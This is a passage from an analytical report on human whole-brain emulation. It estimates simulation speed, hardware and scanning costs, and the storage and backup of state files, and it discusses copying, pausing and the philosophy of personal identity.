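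Longer time steps make a simulation faster but less accurate. When Lu and colleagues compared their one-millisecond steps with steps a thousand times shorter, the neurons' voltages differed by around 5% over one second, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs. They considered this acceptable for matching brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds, but the errors would need much closer checking in an emulation meant to run for years.

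Arithmetic took very little of the time. Each Fudan chip held about six million neurons. At 40 operations per neuron, the top of the range for point neurons, even a chip running at 10¹² FLOP/s would update them all in a quarter of a millisecond. Lu and colleagues attribute the rest of the time to memory access and communication. Roughly doubling the firing rate, from 7 to 15 spikes a second, added only 14 seconds, so most of the delay was probably overhead that each step incurs regardless of how many neurons fire.

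The other large runs suggest the same. The human-scale model achieved 2.4×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the combined peak of the 18,432 LineShine nodes it ran on (about 2.2×10¹⁸ FLOP/s). The simulation on Fugaku ran well below real time even with only about 60 neurons per node. Golosio and colleagues identify communication between nodes as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons.

Given these results, a speed factor of 5 seems optimistic for a first emulation, and a factor below 1 seems quite possible. But the researchers were mainly trying to simulate more neurons or more detail, not to reach real time. A project that had spent tens of billions of dollars on creating an emulation would have good reason to spend heavily on the software that runs it, and hardware will also have improved by then.

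### Buying more speed

Spreading an emulation over more chips gives each chip fewer neurons and synapses to update. With 200,000 H100s, the bandwidth estimates above would allow a speed factor of about 6 to 17 at one spike a second, provided that communication between chips was fast enough.

Simulation speed can rise almost in proportion to the number of nodes, up to a point. Feng and colleagues quadrupled the nodes running their whole-brain model, from 4,608 to 18,432, and achieved 94% of the ideal speedup. Their half-brain model, which has less computation to divide among the nodes, kept 93% of the ideal speedup up to 9,216 nodes but only 71% at 18,432, because the nodes no longer had enough computation to occupy them while messages were in transit. Going from 9,216 to 18,432 nodes made the half-brain simulation only about 1.5 times faster.

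Better chips will not necessarily make emulations faster. An emulation needs enough chips to hold all its synapses, and its speed then depends on how quickly each chip can go through its own memory. If manufacturers double both the capacity and the bandwidth of a chip, half as many chips can hold the emulation, but it runs no faster. Such progress makes emulations cheaper and therefore more numerous. An owner who wants speed can spend the savings on extra chips, until communication between chips limits the speed.

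Neuromorphic hardware could be much faster. BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits whose voltages follow the same sort of equations as a neuron's membrane, so it doesn't have to calculate them in time steps. The circuits store little charge relative to the currents that flow through them, which lets the current version run about 1,000 times faster than a biological neuron. But each chip has only 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses, so a human brain's synapses would fill 1.3 billion chips. At that speed, a signal that takes one millisecond in the brain would also have to arrive in one microsecond, about the time of a single hop on LineShine's network. Running a whole brain this way would require far denser circuits, packed very closely together.

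### Does a slower emulation cost less?

Expectations about speed have differed widely. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap counts an emulation as successful even if it runs at a different speed from the original brain, but its dates are for real-time emulation. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson writes that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, probably over the range from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. He expects a typical emulation to run at about 1,000 times human speed.

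Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a "speed superintelligence", which can do everything a human mind can, but several orders of magnitude faster. His simplest example is an emulation running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

None of the conventional machines described so far could come close to these speeds. With 0.1-millisecond steps, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed must complete each step in 100 nanoseconds, a tenth of the time one hop takes on LineShine. At 10,000 times, it has 10 nanoseconds, and at a million times, the top of Hanson's range, a step is shorter than one clock cycle of today's processors. Hanson assumes specialised hardware and emulations that are already cheap to make, while Bostrom was describing what a mind could be like in principle. Their speeds could be right for some later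 period and still be a poor guide to the first years.

Hanson's rule has a different problem at low speeds. Running an emulation at a tenth of real time takes a tenth of the processing and bandwidth but just as much memory, because every synapse must still be stored. The table shows the effect on an emulation that needs 50,000 H100s to hold its synapses and 24,000 to supply the bandwidth for real time, which is the middle of the range for one spike a second. The table ignores communication.

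| Speed factor | Chips needed | Chip-hours per subjective hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 240,000 | 24,000 |

Below a speed factor of about 2, slowing an emulation down saves electricity but requires just as many chips. Each subjective hour then costs more because it occupies all those chips for longer. Above 2, Hanson's rule holds fairly well because the number of chips rises in proportion to speed. The owner of an early emulation would therefore want to run it as fast as the available chips allow, which is at best a few times faster than real time. Hanson expects retired emulations to live very cheaply at low speeds, but that would not work on this hardware if each ran continuously.

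Emulations could instead take turns on the same chips. If each chip can load 10 gigabytes a second from storage, the fleet can replace one emulation with another in about eight seconds. A hundred emulations could each run for a quarter of an hour a day, and each would cost roughly a hundredth as much as one running full time, plus storage. Cost is then proportional to average speed over the day again, but each emulation runs at normal speed in short bursts and is switched off in between.

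Cheaper, slower memory might also help. Each LineShine node has 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory. An emulation running at a hundredth of real time needs only a hundredth of the bandwidth of a real-time one, so it could keep most of its synapses in the slower memory. Nobody seems to have designed a machine for slow emulations, so it's hard to say how much this would save.

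### Dealing with people at a different speed

At a speed factor of 5, ordinary speech at 150 words a minute would reach an emulation at 30 words per subjective minute. The usual gap of about a fifth of a second between speakers would feel like a second. If a colleague went home at 5 p.m. and returned at 9 the next morning, the emulation would have waited 80 subjective hours. It could slow down for a conversation, but it would still occupy all its chips, so an hour of talking would use an hour of the whole machine's time.

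Emulations would find it easier to interact with others running at the same speed, even at a distance. Hanson calculates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because signals would otherwise take longer than their reaction times. By the same rule, emulations running at 5 times human speed could be up to 3,000 kilometres apart.

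A fast emulation would find physical work alongside people awkward. A human-sized robot would feel sluggish to it, because the limbs can't move faster than their motors and weight allow. Hanson reasons that the body an emulation finds natural to control shrinks in proportion to its speed. At five times human speed, that would be a robot about 35 centimetres tall.

A slow emulation would have the opposite problem. At 1/65 of real time, the best speed of the Fudan simulation, an hour-long meeting would last 55 subjective seconds. A reply that took the emulation ten seconds to speak would take almost eleven minutes for everyone else to hear. Live conversation would be impossible, so people would have to send it messages and wait for its answers. Each day it experienced would last more than two months for its family.

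## How many could run at first, and who would have access to them?

The number of emulations that can run at once is the available hardware divided by the hardware each one needs. The 2026 memo allows 20,000 H100-equivalents per emulation and takes its hardware total from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress. The world will have 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, according to that forecast. That is enough to run 2,000 emulations if all of the hardware is used for them, or 20 if one percent is.

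The newest independent count is lower. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026), an article from the research group Epoch AI, puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100s in May 2026. By the memo's reckoning, that is enough to run 1,000 emulations, or ten using one percent of it. The forecast could still come true. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million in January, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Another year of such growth would take it past 40 million.

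The memo's 20,000 chips are enough only if the program can discard a large share of the synapses. An emulation that keeps them all needs about 50,000 chips, which cuts the number that could run today to 400. The table also shows how many emulations single owners or users of chips could run, including OpenAI, which had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

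| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Emulations at 20,000 each | Emulations at 50,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2026 (forecast) | 40 million | 2,000 | 800 |
| World, May 2026 (estimate) | 20 million | 1,000 | 400 |
| One percent of the May 2026 stock | 200,000 | 10 | 4 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 85 | 34 |
| xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 5 | 2 |

Even 400 is too high an estimate in practice. The chips that run one emulation have to exchange spikes within a fraction of a millisecond, so they must sit close together on a fast network. Chips in data centres too small to hold a whole emulation would be of little use. H100 equivalents are also a poor unit for this estimate, because Epoch AI calculates them from each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic and not from its memory.

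Electricity is another constraint. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents comes to about 1.1 kilowatts each, so an emulation on 50,000 of them would draw 56 megawatts. That is roughly what 44,000 American homes use, whereas a human brain uses about 20 watts.

### What an hour costs

The memo uses a cloud price of $2 per chip-hour. At that price, an emulation on 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour, and one on 50,000 chips costs $100,000 an hour, or nearly $880 million for a year of continuous running.

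The $2 price is for ordinary rentals. Someone who needs 50,000 connected chips at once can't shop around in the same way, and might pay more. Every extra dollar per chip-hour adds $50,000 to the hourly bill.

### Three orders of arrival

Hardware will be cheaper than it is today by the time anyone can make a human emulation. How much cheaper depends on which of three things arrives last: affordable hardware, brain scanning, or the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model. Emulation is called compute-limited if hardware comes last, scan-limited if scanning does, and model-limited if neuroscience does.

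In the compute-limited case, researchers know how to scan and model a human brain but can't afford to run the result. As hardware gets cheaper, the project with the largest budget succeeds first, and one emulation uses most of the hardware it can buy. By the 2008 roadmap's rule that a tenfold difference in cost shifts the date by about five years, a government or company with $1 billion for hardware would have its emulation some 15 years before anyone with $1 million. The gap would be longer if memory determined the price, since memory has improved more slowly than processing. For years there would be only a few emulations, all controlled by states or very large firms. Sandberg expects plenty of warning in this case, because emulations of smaller animals would already be working.

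If scanning or neuroscience is the last piece to be ready, hardware will keep getting cheaper in the meantime. This creates a hardware overhang, meaning that when emulation first works, there is already enough cheap hardware to run many instances, or fast ones, from the start. Neuroscience is less predictable than scanning. Sandberg thinks a breakthrough could come suddenly, after so long without visible progress that most people had stopped watching the field.

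A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, explains why emulation might produce such a jump even though most technologies improve smoothly. Suppose an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby. Our lock-picking tools could improve for years and get us none of it, and then we would get all of it at once when the lock opened. Researchers would likewise be copying a finished design, the brain, so most of the benefit might arrive with the last missing piece. The comparison is weaker if partial models turn out to be useful along the way, or if early emulations work badly and take years to fix.

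The next table shows how many emulations could run if hardware were 100 or 10,000 times cheaper. It assumes that each emulation needs 50,000 H100-equivalents and that the total value of the world's AI chips stays the same as today.

| Price of hardware | Cost of one emulation per hour | Emulations on all AI chips | Emulations on one percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | $100,000 | 400 | 4 |
| 100 times cheaper | $1,000 | 40,000 | 400 |
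| 10,000 times cheaper | $10 | 4 million | 40,000 |

Other people would be using these chips, mostly for AI, and anyone who wanted to run emulations would have to outbid them. The number of emulations running would therefore depend on how much their owners could earn from them or were willing to spend, up to the maximum given in the table.

The supercomputers mentioned earlier give a rough idea of how long such price falls take. Memory grew 540-fold between Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and El Capitan in 2024. If the two machines had cost the same, memory would be getting cheaper at a rate of a hundredfold in about 15 years, or ten-thousandfold in about 29. At that rate, it would be several hundred times cheaper than now by the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation.

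All this suggests a hardware overhang for an emulation at the moderate level of detail. El Capitan already has enough memory for one, while whole-brain scanning and the rules of long-term plasticity are a long way off. Schons omits hardware from his list of what the field needs to work on because he expects AI and computing in general to supply it. But if an emulation had to track the chemistry inside cells, it would need tens of billions of H100s, and scanning and neuroscience could be ready decades before the hardware.

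### The argument about late arrival

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considered the same question for AI. Hans Moravec and others had argued that once computers as powerful as a brain were cheap, someone would write the software for human-level AI within about two decades. Against this, Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) cited his and Shulman's finding that better hardware improved AI only weakly in many fields. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Progress in AI might therefore depend on rare insights, which ten times as many researchers would not produce ten times as fast.

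If software is the last obstacle, computers will already be more powerful than one copy needs by the time the software works, so its makers can run many copies immediately. If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and the number of copies can grow only as fast as hardware improves. Sandberg concluded that an early arrival would be gradual and a late one abrupt, and he found it hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and gradual.

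The evidence about AI is weaker now, since much of the progress after 2010 came from using more hardware. The reasoning about copies doesn't depend on that evidence, and Sandberg added that the reasoning also applies to emulations if neuroscience delays them.

But a late and smooth arrival is easier to imagine for emulations. In the 2010 argument, the hardware needed for human-level AI is roughly known, so a long delay after it becomes available must come from software. For emulations, plausible estimates of the hardware needed span many orders of magnitude. If emulating a brain takes far more detail than researchers expect, the hardware for it will arrive late, and the first emulations will still be few and expensive. The same would happen if hardware stopped getting cheaper.

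### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

Sandberg's 2014 model puts numbers on these possibilities. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times over and looks at the spread of the results. He generated 100,000 scenarios, and for each one he drew:

- a level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology and varying by about one level in the 2008 roadmap's list
- a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely
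- a future course for computing power per dollar, from an S-shaped curve fitted to a random resample of historical data
- a date within 30 years for the start of serious research on scanning and interpreting whole brains
- the time until scanning succeeds, averaging about ten years
- the time until the neuroscience succeeds, with a much wider spread (a standard deviation of 30 years)

In each scenario, emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements is met. It arrives before 2064 in half of the successful scenarios, before 2053 in a quarter and before 2040 in only 2.4%.

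Hardware caused the delay most often, but that result depends on the data. Sandberg's main version uses price data from Koh and Magee. He also tried an older dataset from Nordhaus, and then a plain exponential instead of the S-shaped curve.

| Version | Median arrival | Hardware last | Neuroscience last | Scanning last | Hardware never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee's data | 2064 | 56% | 35% | 8% | 20% of all scenarios |
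| Nordhaus's data | 2059 | 32% | 51% | 17% | 51% of all scenarios |
| Exponential curve | 2115 | Nearly always | Rarely | Rarely | Not reported |

In the main version, the compute-limited scenarios tended to come later than the others, the opposite of what one would expect from the 2010 argument. Sandberg gives two reasons. First, he assumed that research would start within 30 years, which keeps the scanning and neuroscience dates fairly early. Second, in some scenarios computing power only just reaches the requirement before it levels off. With the exponential curve, emulation arrives very late and the overhang is generally mild.

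Sandberg also calculated how many emulations $1 million of hardware could run when emulation first arrived. In the compute-limited scenarios, it could run between a thousandth of an emulation and one, because the budget had only just become sufficient. Among the other scenarios, the most tightly clustered half stayed below a thousand emulations, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10¹⁶.

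Sandberg doubts these extreme cases, and his own figures support his doubt. At the top of the model's 90% range for the year 2100, one dollar buys 3×10⁵² operations a second. He cites an estimate that a computer using single atoms as bits could perform up to 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram, so one dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of that computer.

The model has two other weaknesses as a guide to the first emulations. It counts only processing, on the assumption that there will be enough memory many years before there is enough processing power. If memory determines the size of the machine, as it does for event-driven emulations, adequate hardware arrives later and the overhang is smaller. The model also leaves out the cost of scanning, so a shortage of money never delays a scan, even though a first human scan would probably cost more than any project in the model can spend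 on computing. Scanning should therefore probably come last more often than the model's 8% of the time.

Sandberg says that the model mostly combines his own guesses. Its most useful result may be how easily its answer changes. Switching from one set of historical prices to another made neuroscience, instead of hardware, the most likely cause of delay.

### Paying for a scan

Estimates of the cost of a first human brain scan range from about $4 billion to $100 billion. Schons cites an estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that 20 electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in five years of continuous work. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take roughly 200,000 microscope-years. The memo puts the cost at around $100 billion.

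Its $4 billion figure is for expansion microscopy, with 16,000 microscopes at up to $250,000 each running for a year. One or two thousand people would also be needed to prepare the tissue, which would be cut into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. The figure assumes that someone can build a microscope with the speed of one existing kind and the resolution of another. With the microscopes that have produced the best images of this type so far, the imaging would take about 900,000 microscope-years. If the modellers need more proteins than one round of staining can show, the imaging costs multiply.

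Tracing the neurons could cost even more than imaging them. At Schons's figure of about $1,000 per neuron for mice, a human connectome would cost $86 trillion. He thinks automation could eventually bring the whole process down to ten cents per neuron, or $8.6 billion for a human brain. That is comparable to the Human Genome Project and the James Webb Space Telescope, which each cost around $10 billion, but more than the roughly $8 billion Schons estimates the whole world spent on basic neuroscience in the past ten years.

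The images come to about a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. The memo estimates that even if compression reduced them a hundredfold, storing them would cost $2.4 billion a year in the cloud, or $100 million to $500 million for private hardware. The finished map takes up only a few petabytes. A project could delete the images to save money, but it could then no longer check doubtful connections, because scanning destroys the brain.

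All of this is a one-off cost per person, because every instance can start from a copy of the same state file. The cost of the neuroscience can be shared across people if they differ mostly in their wiring and not in the rules their neurons follow. The experiments to find those rules might then need little repetition for each new brain. The memo's guess is that they would cost anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion. Running costs recur every hour for every instance.

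Later scans should be cheaper than the first. Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost $200 million to $300 million and each later one $50 million to $75 million, because the first project pays for the equipment. If human scans followed the same pattern and the first cost $4 billion, later ones would cost about $1 billion each.

At today's hardware prices, $4 billion would run one emulation for four and a half years. With hardware 100 times cheaper, it would run one for more than 450 years. An overhang therefore makes it far more attractive to run another instance of someone already scanned than to scan someone new. If a thousand instances of one person were run, a $4 billion scan would cost $4 million per instance. Sandberg expects that in scan-limited scenarios a few brains may serve as templates for many emulations. The same could happen after a breakthrough in neuroscience, unless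 scanning had also become cheap by then.

### Who would be scanned first?

No project has published a plan for choosing the first person, so any answer has to be inferred from the practical constraints. The scan is fatal to anyone still alive, so the first person would probably be someone who has just died or is about to. The brain has to be in good condition, which rules out most people with dementia or a major stroke. The project would also need a way to judge whether the emulation resembled the original, such as long interviews, psychological tests and recordings from before death. A terminally ill volunteer with a healthy brain and some months left to live would meet all these conditions.

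Such a volunteer would take a large risk, since the emulation might turn out confused or mentally ill. People with other options would be wise to wait until emulation had worked for someone else.

A sponsor hoping to earn money would prefer someone in mid-career with rare skills, but such a person also has the most to lose. The first person emulated and the first to be widely copied may therefore be different people. If there is an overhang, there might be little time between the two, and whoever had been scanned by then would have a great advantage in numbers.

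In the model-limited case, some candidates might have died long before emulation became possible. Chemically fixed brains can be stored until neuroscientists know how to model them. Scans could be stored too, but few sponsors would spend billions on scanning a human brain before anyone knew how to use the result.

A generic emulation, built from many people's data, would avoid the choice, but a sponsor who wanted a specific person's skills would still have to pay for a separate scan.

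### Files and hardware

Whoever paid for the scan would presumably hold the state file at first, whatever the law later decided about ownership. The person scanned would not automatically control it. The holder would also need hardware to run it.

Whether hardware or state files are scarcer depends on which becomes available first. In the compute-limited case, there may be more state files than machines able to run them, and the machines' owners decide which emulations run. With a hardware overhang, almost any large company could supply the machines, and the few holders of state files could set the terms of access.

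Hardware ownership is already concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, with Google holding the most. But owners and users are often different companies. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, and Google's own AI lab can't use much of Google's computing power, partly because Google rents it to others.

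Rental would make short runs affordable to many more organisations. At today's prices, a week of one emulation would cost about $17 million, which a rich university or a wealthy family could pay once, though not every week. If hardware were 100 times cheaper, the same week would cost $168,000. If it were 10,000 times cheaper, an emulation could run all year for about $88,000, and families could afford to keep a relative running.

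Rental also gives the cloud companies a veto. Very few of them could offer 50,000 connected chips, and each could refuse to host emulations or demand to know who was running them. Once cheaper hardware let hundreds of smaller providers do the same job, any one refusal would matter much less.

Public funding could change who gets the first emulation, especially in the compute-limited case, where an extra $1 billion brings the date forward by years. A government could run it on its own supercomputer without asking a cloud company, pay for scans of people whom no investor would choose, and attach conditions to the use of the files. Neuroscientists increasingly share their data in open repositories, and a public project would normally do the same with a mouse connectome. Publishing a person's state file would be a harder decision, because anyone who could rent the hardware could then run that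 person.

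## What would copying, pausing and storing an emulation involve?

"Copying an emulation" can mean four things. Someone can duplicate its state file, which creates a second file but doesn't start another instance. They can start a second instance from the file. They can save a snapshot, which records a running emulation at a chosen moment. Or they can move an instance by saving a snapshot, sending it to other hardware and starting it there. If anyone then restarts the emulation on the original hardware, two instances will be running.

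Copying an emulation's file costs about as much as the drives that hold the copy. Running a second instance requires another 50,000 or so H100s, which together rent for about $100,000 an hour today.

### How big is a state file?

About 100 bits are enough to record which neurons a synapse connects, where it sits on the receiving neuron, its type and its strength. For 170 trillion synapses, that comes to about 2 petabytes. The neurons' own settings, at 1,000 bits per neuron, add only 11 terabytes.

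This 2-petabyte file describes the brain's lasting structure, which a scan would provide. A running emulation also has voltages, spikes in transit and synapses that have only partly recovered from their last signal. A snapshot of all this is as big as the memory in use, about 4 petabytes on 50,000 H100s.

If emulation from a scan works, the smaller file should be enough to restart someone, because the first instance also has to start without any brain activity, from a scan of dead tissue. But the emulation would lose its train of thought, and perhaps any recent memories that had not yet become lasting changes in its synapses.

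| Connection | 2-petabyte file | 4-petabyte snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 185 days | 370 days |
| 100 gigabits per second | 1.9 days | 3.7 days |
| Drives beside each chip, 10 gigabytes per second per chip | 4 seconds | 8 seconds |

If the connection is slow, sending tapes is quicker. A common tape cartridge, the LTO-9, holds 18 terabytes, so the smaller file would need 112 of them, which would fit in a large suitcase. Ten tape drives would take about six days to write them.

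### What does storage cost?

Ordinary cloud storage costs about $20 per terabyte per month, or $40,000 a month for a 2-petabyte file. Buying storage hardware costs very roughly $10 to $50 per terabyte, or $20,000 to $100,000 for the file, plus electricity and replacements. Tape is usually cheaper than disk for rarely read data. The cost of running an emulation for one hour would cover two and a half months of cloud storage, or the purchase of the hardware.

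Running one instance for a year costs as much as keeping about 1,800 state files, or 900 full snapshots, in the cloud for that year. Running costs more because it requires fast memory. At $2 an hour for a chip with 80 gigabytes, a terabyte of fast memory costs about $18,000 a month, some 900 times as much as a terabyte of cloud storage. Cheaper hardware will close this gap only if the price of fast memory falls much faster than the price of storage.

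Stored copies could outnumber running instances by hundreds or thousands to one. Most would probably be earlier versions of the same few people, since scanning someone new would cost billions of dollars.

### Backups

Sandberg and Bostrom list backup copies among the personal benefits of emulation, if people can settle their worries about identity. Early emulations would need backups just to keep running. If each chip fails once every five years on average, one of 50,000 chips fails about every 53 minutes, and each failure wipes out the current state of 1.7 million neurons. The emulation then has to restart from the last snapshot.

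Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. At that interval, an early emulation running in real time would spend under 3% of its time saving snapshots to drives beside the chips. A failure would erase at most the last few minutes from its memory, though anyone it had been talking to would still remember them.

Keeping every snapshot from one year would take 420 exabytes (420 million terabytes) and cost $8.4 billion a month in cloud storage, so the owner would have to overwrite most of them and keep perhaps one a day.

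Some backups should also be kept in another building in case of fire. A full snapshot takes 3.7 days to send at 100 gigabits per second, which is too slow for daily backups, but after the first full copy, only the changes need to be sent. Recording a changed synapse takes about 10 bytes, six to identify it and four for its new strength. If 1% of synapses underwent lasting changes in a day, the file of changes would be 17 terabytes, which would take 23 minutes to send and cost $340 a month to store. Nobody knows the real percentage, but even if every synapse changed, the new strengths would take up only 0.7 petabytes.

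The same method greatly reduces the storage needed for many copies of one person. A thousand copies that had each lived one day since the same snapshot would need about 19 petabytes instead of 2,000, assuming the same 1% of changes. Running instances can't save nearly as much memory by sharing data. They could share the addresses of the receiving neurons, but those take up only about 4 of the roughly 24 bytes of memory each synapse needs. The other 20 hold values that change constantly and differently in each instance.

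### Pausing and taking turns

An owner who saves a snapshot and stops the emulation can use the whole machine for something else. The emulation notices no gap, because its next moment follows directly from its last. Storing a full snapshot in the cloud for a month costs $80,000, which is less than running the emulation for an hour, so pausing is an obvious response when chips become scarce or expensive. Whether an owner may pause an emulation without its consent is a legal question.

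A long pause still has drawbacks for the emulation. After five years, its friends are five years older and its professional knowledge is out of date. While paused, it also depends on someone to keep paying for storage and maintaining software that can read the file. Hanson similarly argues that the life expectancy of emulations that retire to very low speeds depends on how stable the society around them is.

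Pausing also lets emulations take turns on the same hardware. If the drives can't load one emulation while saving the previous one, each changeover takes 16 seconds and uses about $440 of machine time. Changeovers waste less than 2% of the machine's time if each turn lasts 15 minutes, but about a fifth if each lasts one minute.

A machine that switches between emulations has to be built for it, since a hundred snapshots need 8 terabytes of drive space per chip. If the snapshots were instead in a central store that supplied one terabyte a second to the whole machine, loading one would take 67 minutes and use $111,000 of machine time. Turns would then have to last for days. Emulations that share a machine could leave each other messages but couldn't hold a conversation, because only one runs at a time.

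### Copies made for one task

Hanson uses the word "spur" for a copy made at the start of a working day that retires or ends at the end of it. Many spurs in his scenario exist for one subjective hour, and they do most of the work. He estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three. Eliminating rest would save about that much, because a worker who spends 8 to 12 hours of every 24 at work needs two to three hours of running time for each hour worked, while a spur can start fresh and end before it gets tired.

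The drawback is that the original learns nothing from the task. If a spur writes a report, the report survives, but what the spur learned about the subject is lost when it ends. Spurs are therefore best for work that teaches the worker little.

An owner with only one machine could still use the technique by saving a snapshot of the emulation, having it do the task and hand over the result, and then restoring the snapshot. The restored emulation gets the result but has no memory of the work. The task takes as much machine time as it would on a second machine.

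Spurs can also protect secrets. Hanson suggests using them in counselling, auditing and police work, where a spur could examine private records and report only whether it had found a violation. In another example, one emulation wants to show a second that the second would agree with a decision if it knew the confidential reasons. Each sends a spur into a sealed "safe", where the two spurs can talk freely, and only a single yes or no comes out. This works only if the spurs end afterwards.

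### Why copies diverge and can't be merged

Two instances started from the same snapshot have the same memories and habits. Once their inputs differ, even by a single word spoken to one of them, different neurons fire and different synapses change, so their memories begin to differ.

Two copies of an emulation may diverge even with identical inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom note that networks of only three neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences growing until the copies' activity no longer matches. Random noise in the program, or chips adding up signals in a slightly different order, could be enough to cause this. Sandberg and Bostrom still count both copies as successful emulations as long as each stays within the range of what the original might have done with the same noise.

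Nobody has a method for merging two instances back into one person with both sets of memories. Programmers can combine two edited versions of a document when the edits are in different places, but a memory involves many synapses, and each synapse contributes to many memories. If one instance has strengthened a synapse by 10% and the other has weakened it by 10%, averaging them restores the old strength and undoes what both had learned. Some synapses will also exist in only one instance. After a few minutes apart, the changes might be small enough to add together without much interference, but nobody has been able to test this.

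That leaves the ways people already share experience, such as talking and taking notes. One instance could also play back a recording of everything the other saw and heard, but playback would take as long as the original experience, and the instance would remember watching instead of acting.

### Which one is the original?

Suppose a technician saves a snapshot of an emulation called Ana, wipes the machine, and starts two instances from the snapshot on new hardware. Both remember being Ana, and they have an equal claim to be her.

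The two instances can't both be Ana in the strict sense. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes qualitative identity, which is exact similarity, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. The instances begin as qualitatively identical. But if Ana were numerically identical to each of them, they would have to be numerically identical to each other, and they aren't, because there are two of them.

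Philosophers usually discuss copying as a problem of fission. *Personal Identity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a case in which surgeons transplant the two halves of someone's brain into different bodies, producing two people with the original's memories and character. The case is hardest for psychological theories, according to which a person survives as whoever inherits their mental life in the right way, because both people inherit it that way.

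One answer is that a person survives only if she has no more than one successor at a time. She then survives if one half of her brain is transplanted but dies if both are. By this rule, Ana survives only if the second machine fails to start. The rule gives an even stranger result for backups. If Ana runs for ten years and someone then starts her old snapshot, the emulation that has been running stops being the person whose snapshot was saved.

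David Lewis defended another answer, that two people were present all along and shared the same thoughts until the split, like two roads that share a stretch before they fork. Copying would then not be fatal, but the number of people on Ana's machine today would depend on how many times anyone ever copies her.

The philosopher David Chalmers applies these theories to the step from brain to emulation. If a scan left his brain unharmed, there would be both the original, BioDave, and the emulation, DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave would keep his house and friends because he is Dave. But if DigiDave isn't Dave when the brain survives, it's hard to see how destroying the brain could turn him into Dave. To argue the other side, Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of the brain with equivalent circuits each month for 100 months. It's hard to name a month in which Dave dies, and if he survives the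 slow process, he should arguably survive a faster or even an instant one.

Some philosophers avoid the first argument by saying that a person survives as their closest continuer, which is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave if he doesn't. On this view, the first person to be emulated would survive as the emulation, since the scan leaves no living brain. But the view doesn't settle which of Ana's two instances would be her, because they are equally close. Chalmers thinks the best reply for someone who believes people can survive uploading is to treat the case as fission, with Dave surviving as both BioDave and DigiDave. Chalmers leans towards thinking people would survive, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He would be much more confident about gradual replacement, which no existing scanning method offers.

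Parfit's own answer is that identity isn't what matters. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, he compares a person to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later under the same name and rules. Someone who knows this and still asks whether it is the same club is only asking what to call it. He thinks a person's life is likewise a series of experiences linked by cause and memory, with no separate self that would have to end up in one copy or the other. If he were about to divide, he would conclude that neither successor would be him, but that this was "about as good - or as bad - as ordinary survival". On this view, Ana has as much reason to care about each instance as she ordinarily has to care about her own future.

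Chalmers accepts that Parfit could be right, but also takes seriously the possibility that there is a further fact about who survives. If there is such a fact, someone could know everything physical and mental about the case without knowing it. No experiment on emulations could settle the question, because every copy would sincerely report having survived.

*Fission, sameness, and survival* objects that Parfit's account proves too much because, by his own definitions, the relation that matters holds between the two successors as well as between each of them and the original. If so, each of Ana's instances would survive in the other. That might be awkward for the theory, but it would comfort a spur that was about to end.

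Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive teletransportation, in which their body is destroyed and an exact copy is built elsewhere. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. The survey had no question about uploading.

Emulations might have to decide for themselves whether ending a copy counts as death before they agree to be copied. Hanson expects them to think of the end of a spur, a copy run for a short task such as an hour's work, as forgetting part of a day rather than as dying. The instance that continues can easily accept this view. The spur also remembers agreeing to the plan, but it may feel differently when its hour ends.

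## What work could early emulations do, and at what price?

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expects copies to do most of the work in an economy of emulations, because copying would make skilled labour almost as cheap as the hardware it runs on. He explains why with the example of an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her possessions, spouse or job but would already know contract law. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to cover its hardware and have a life worth living.

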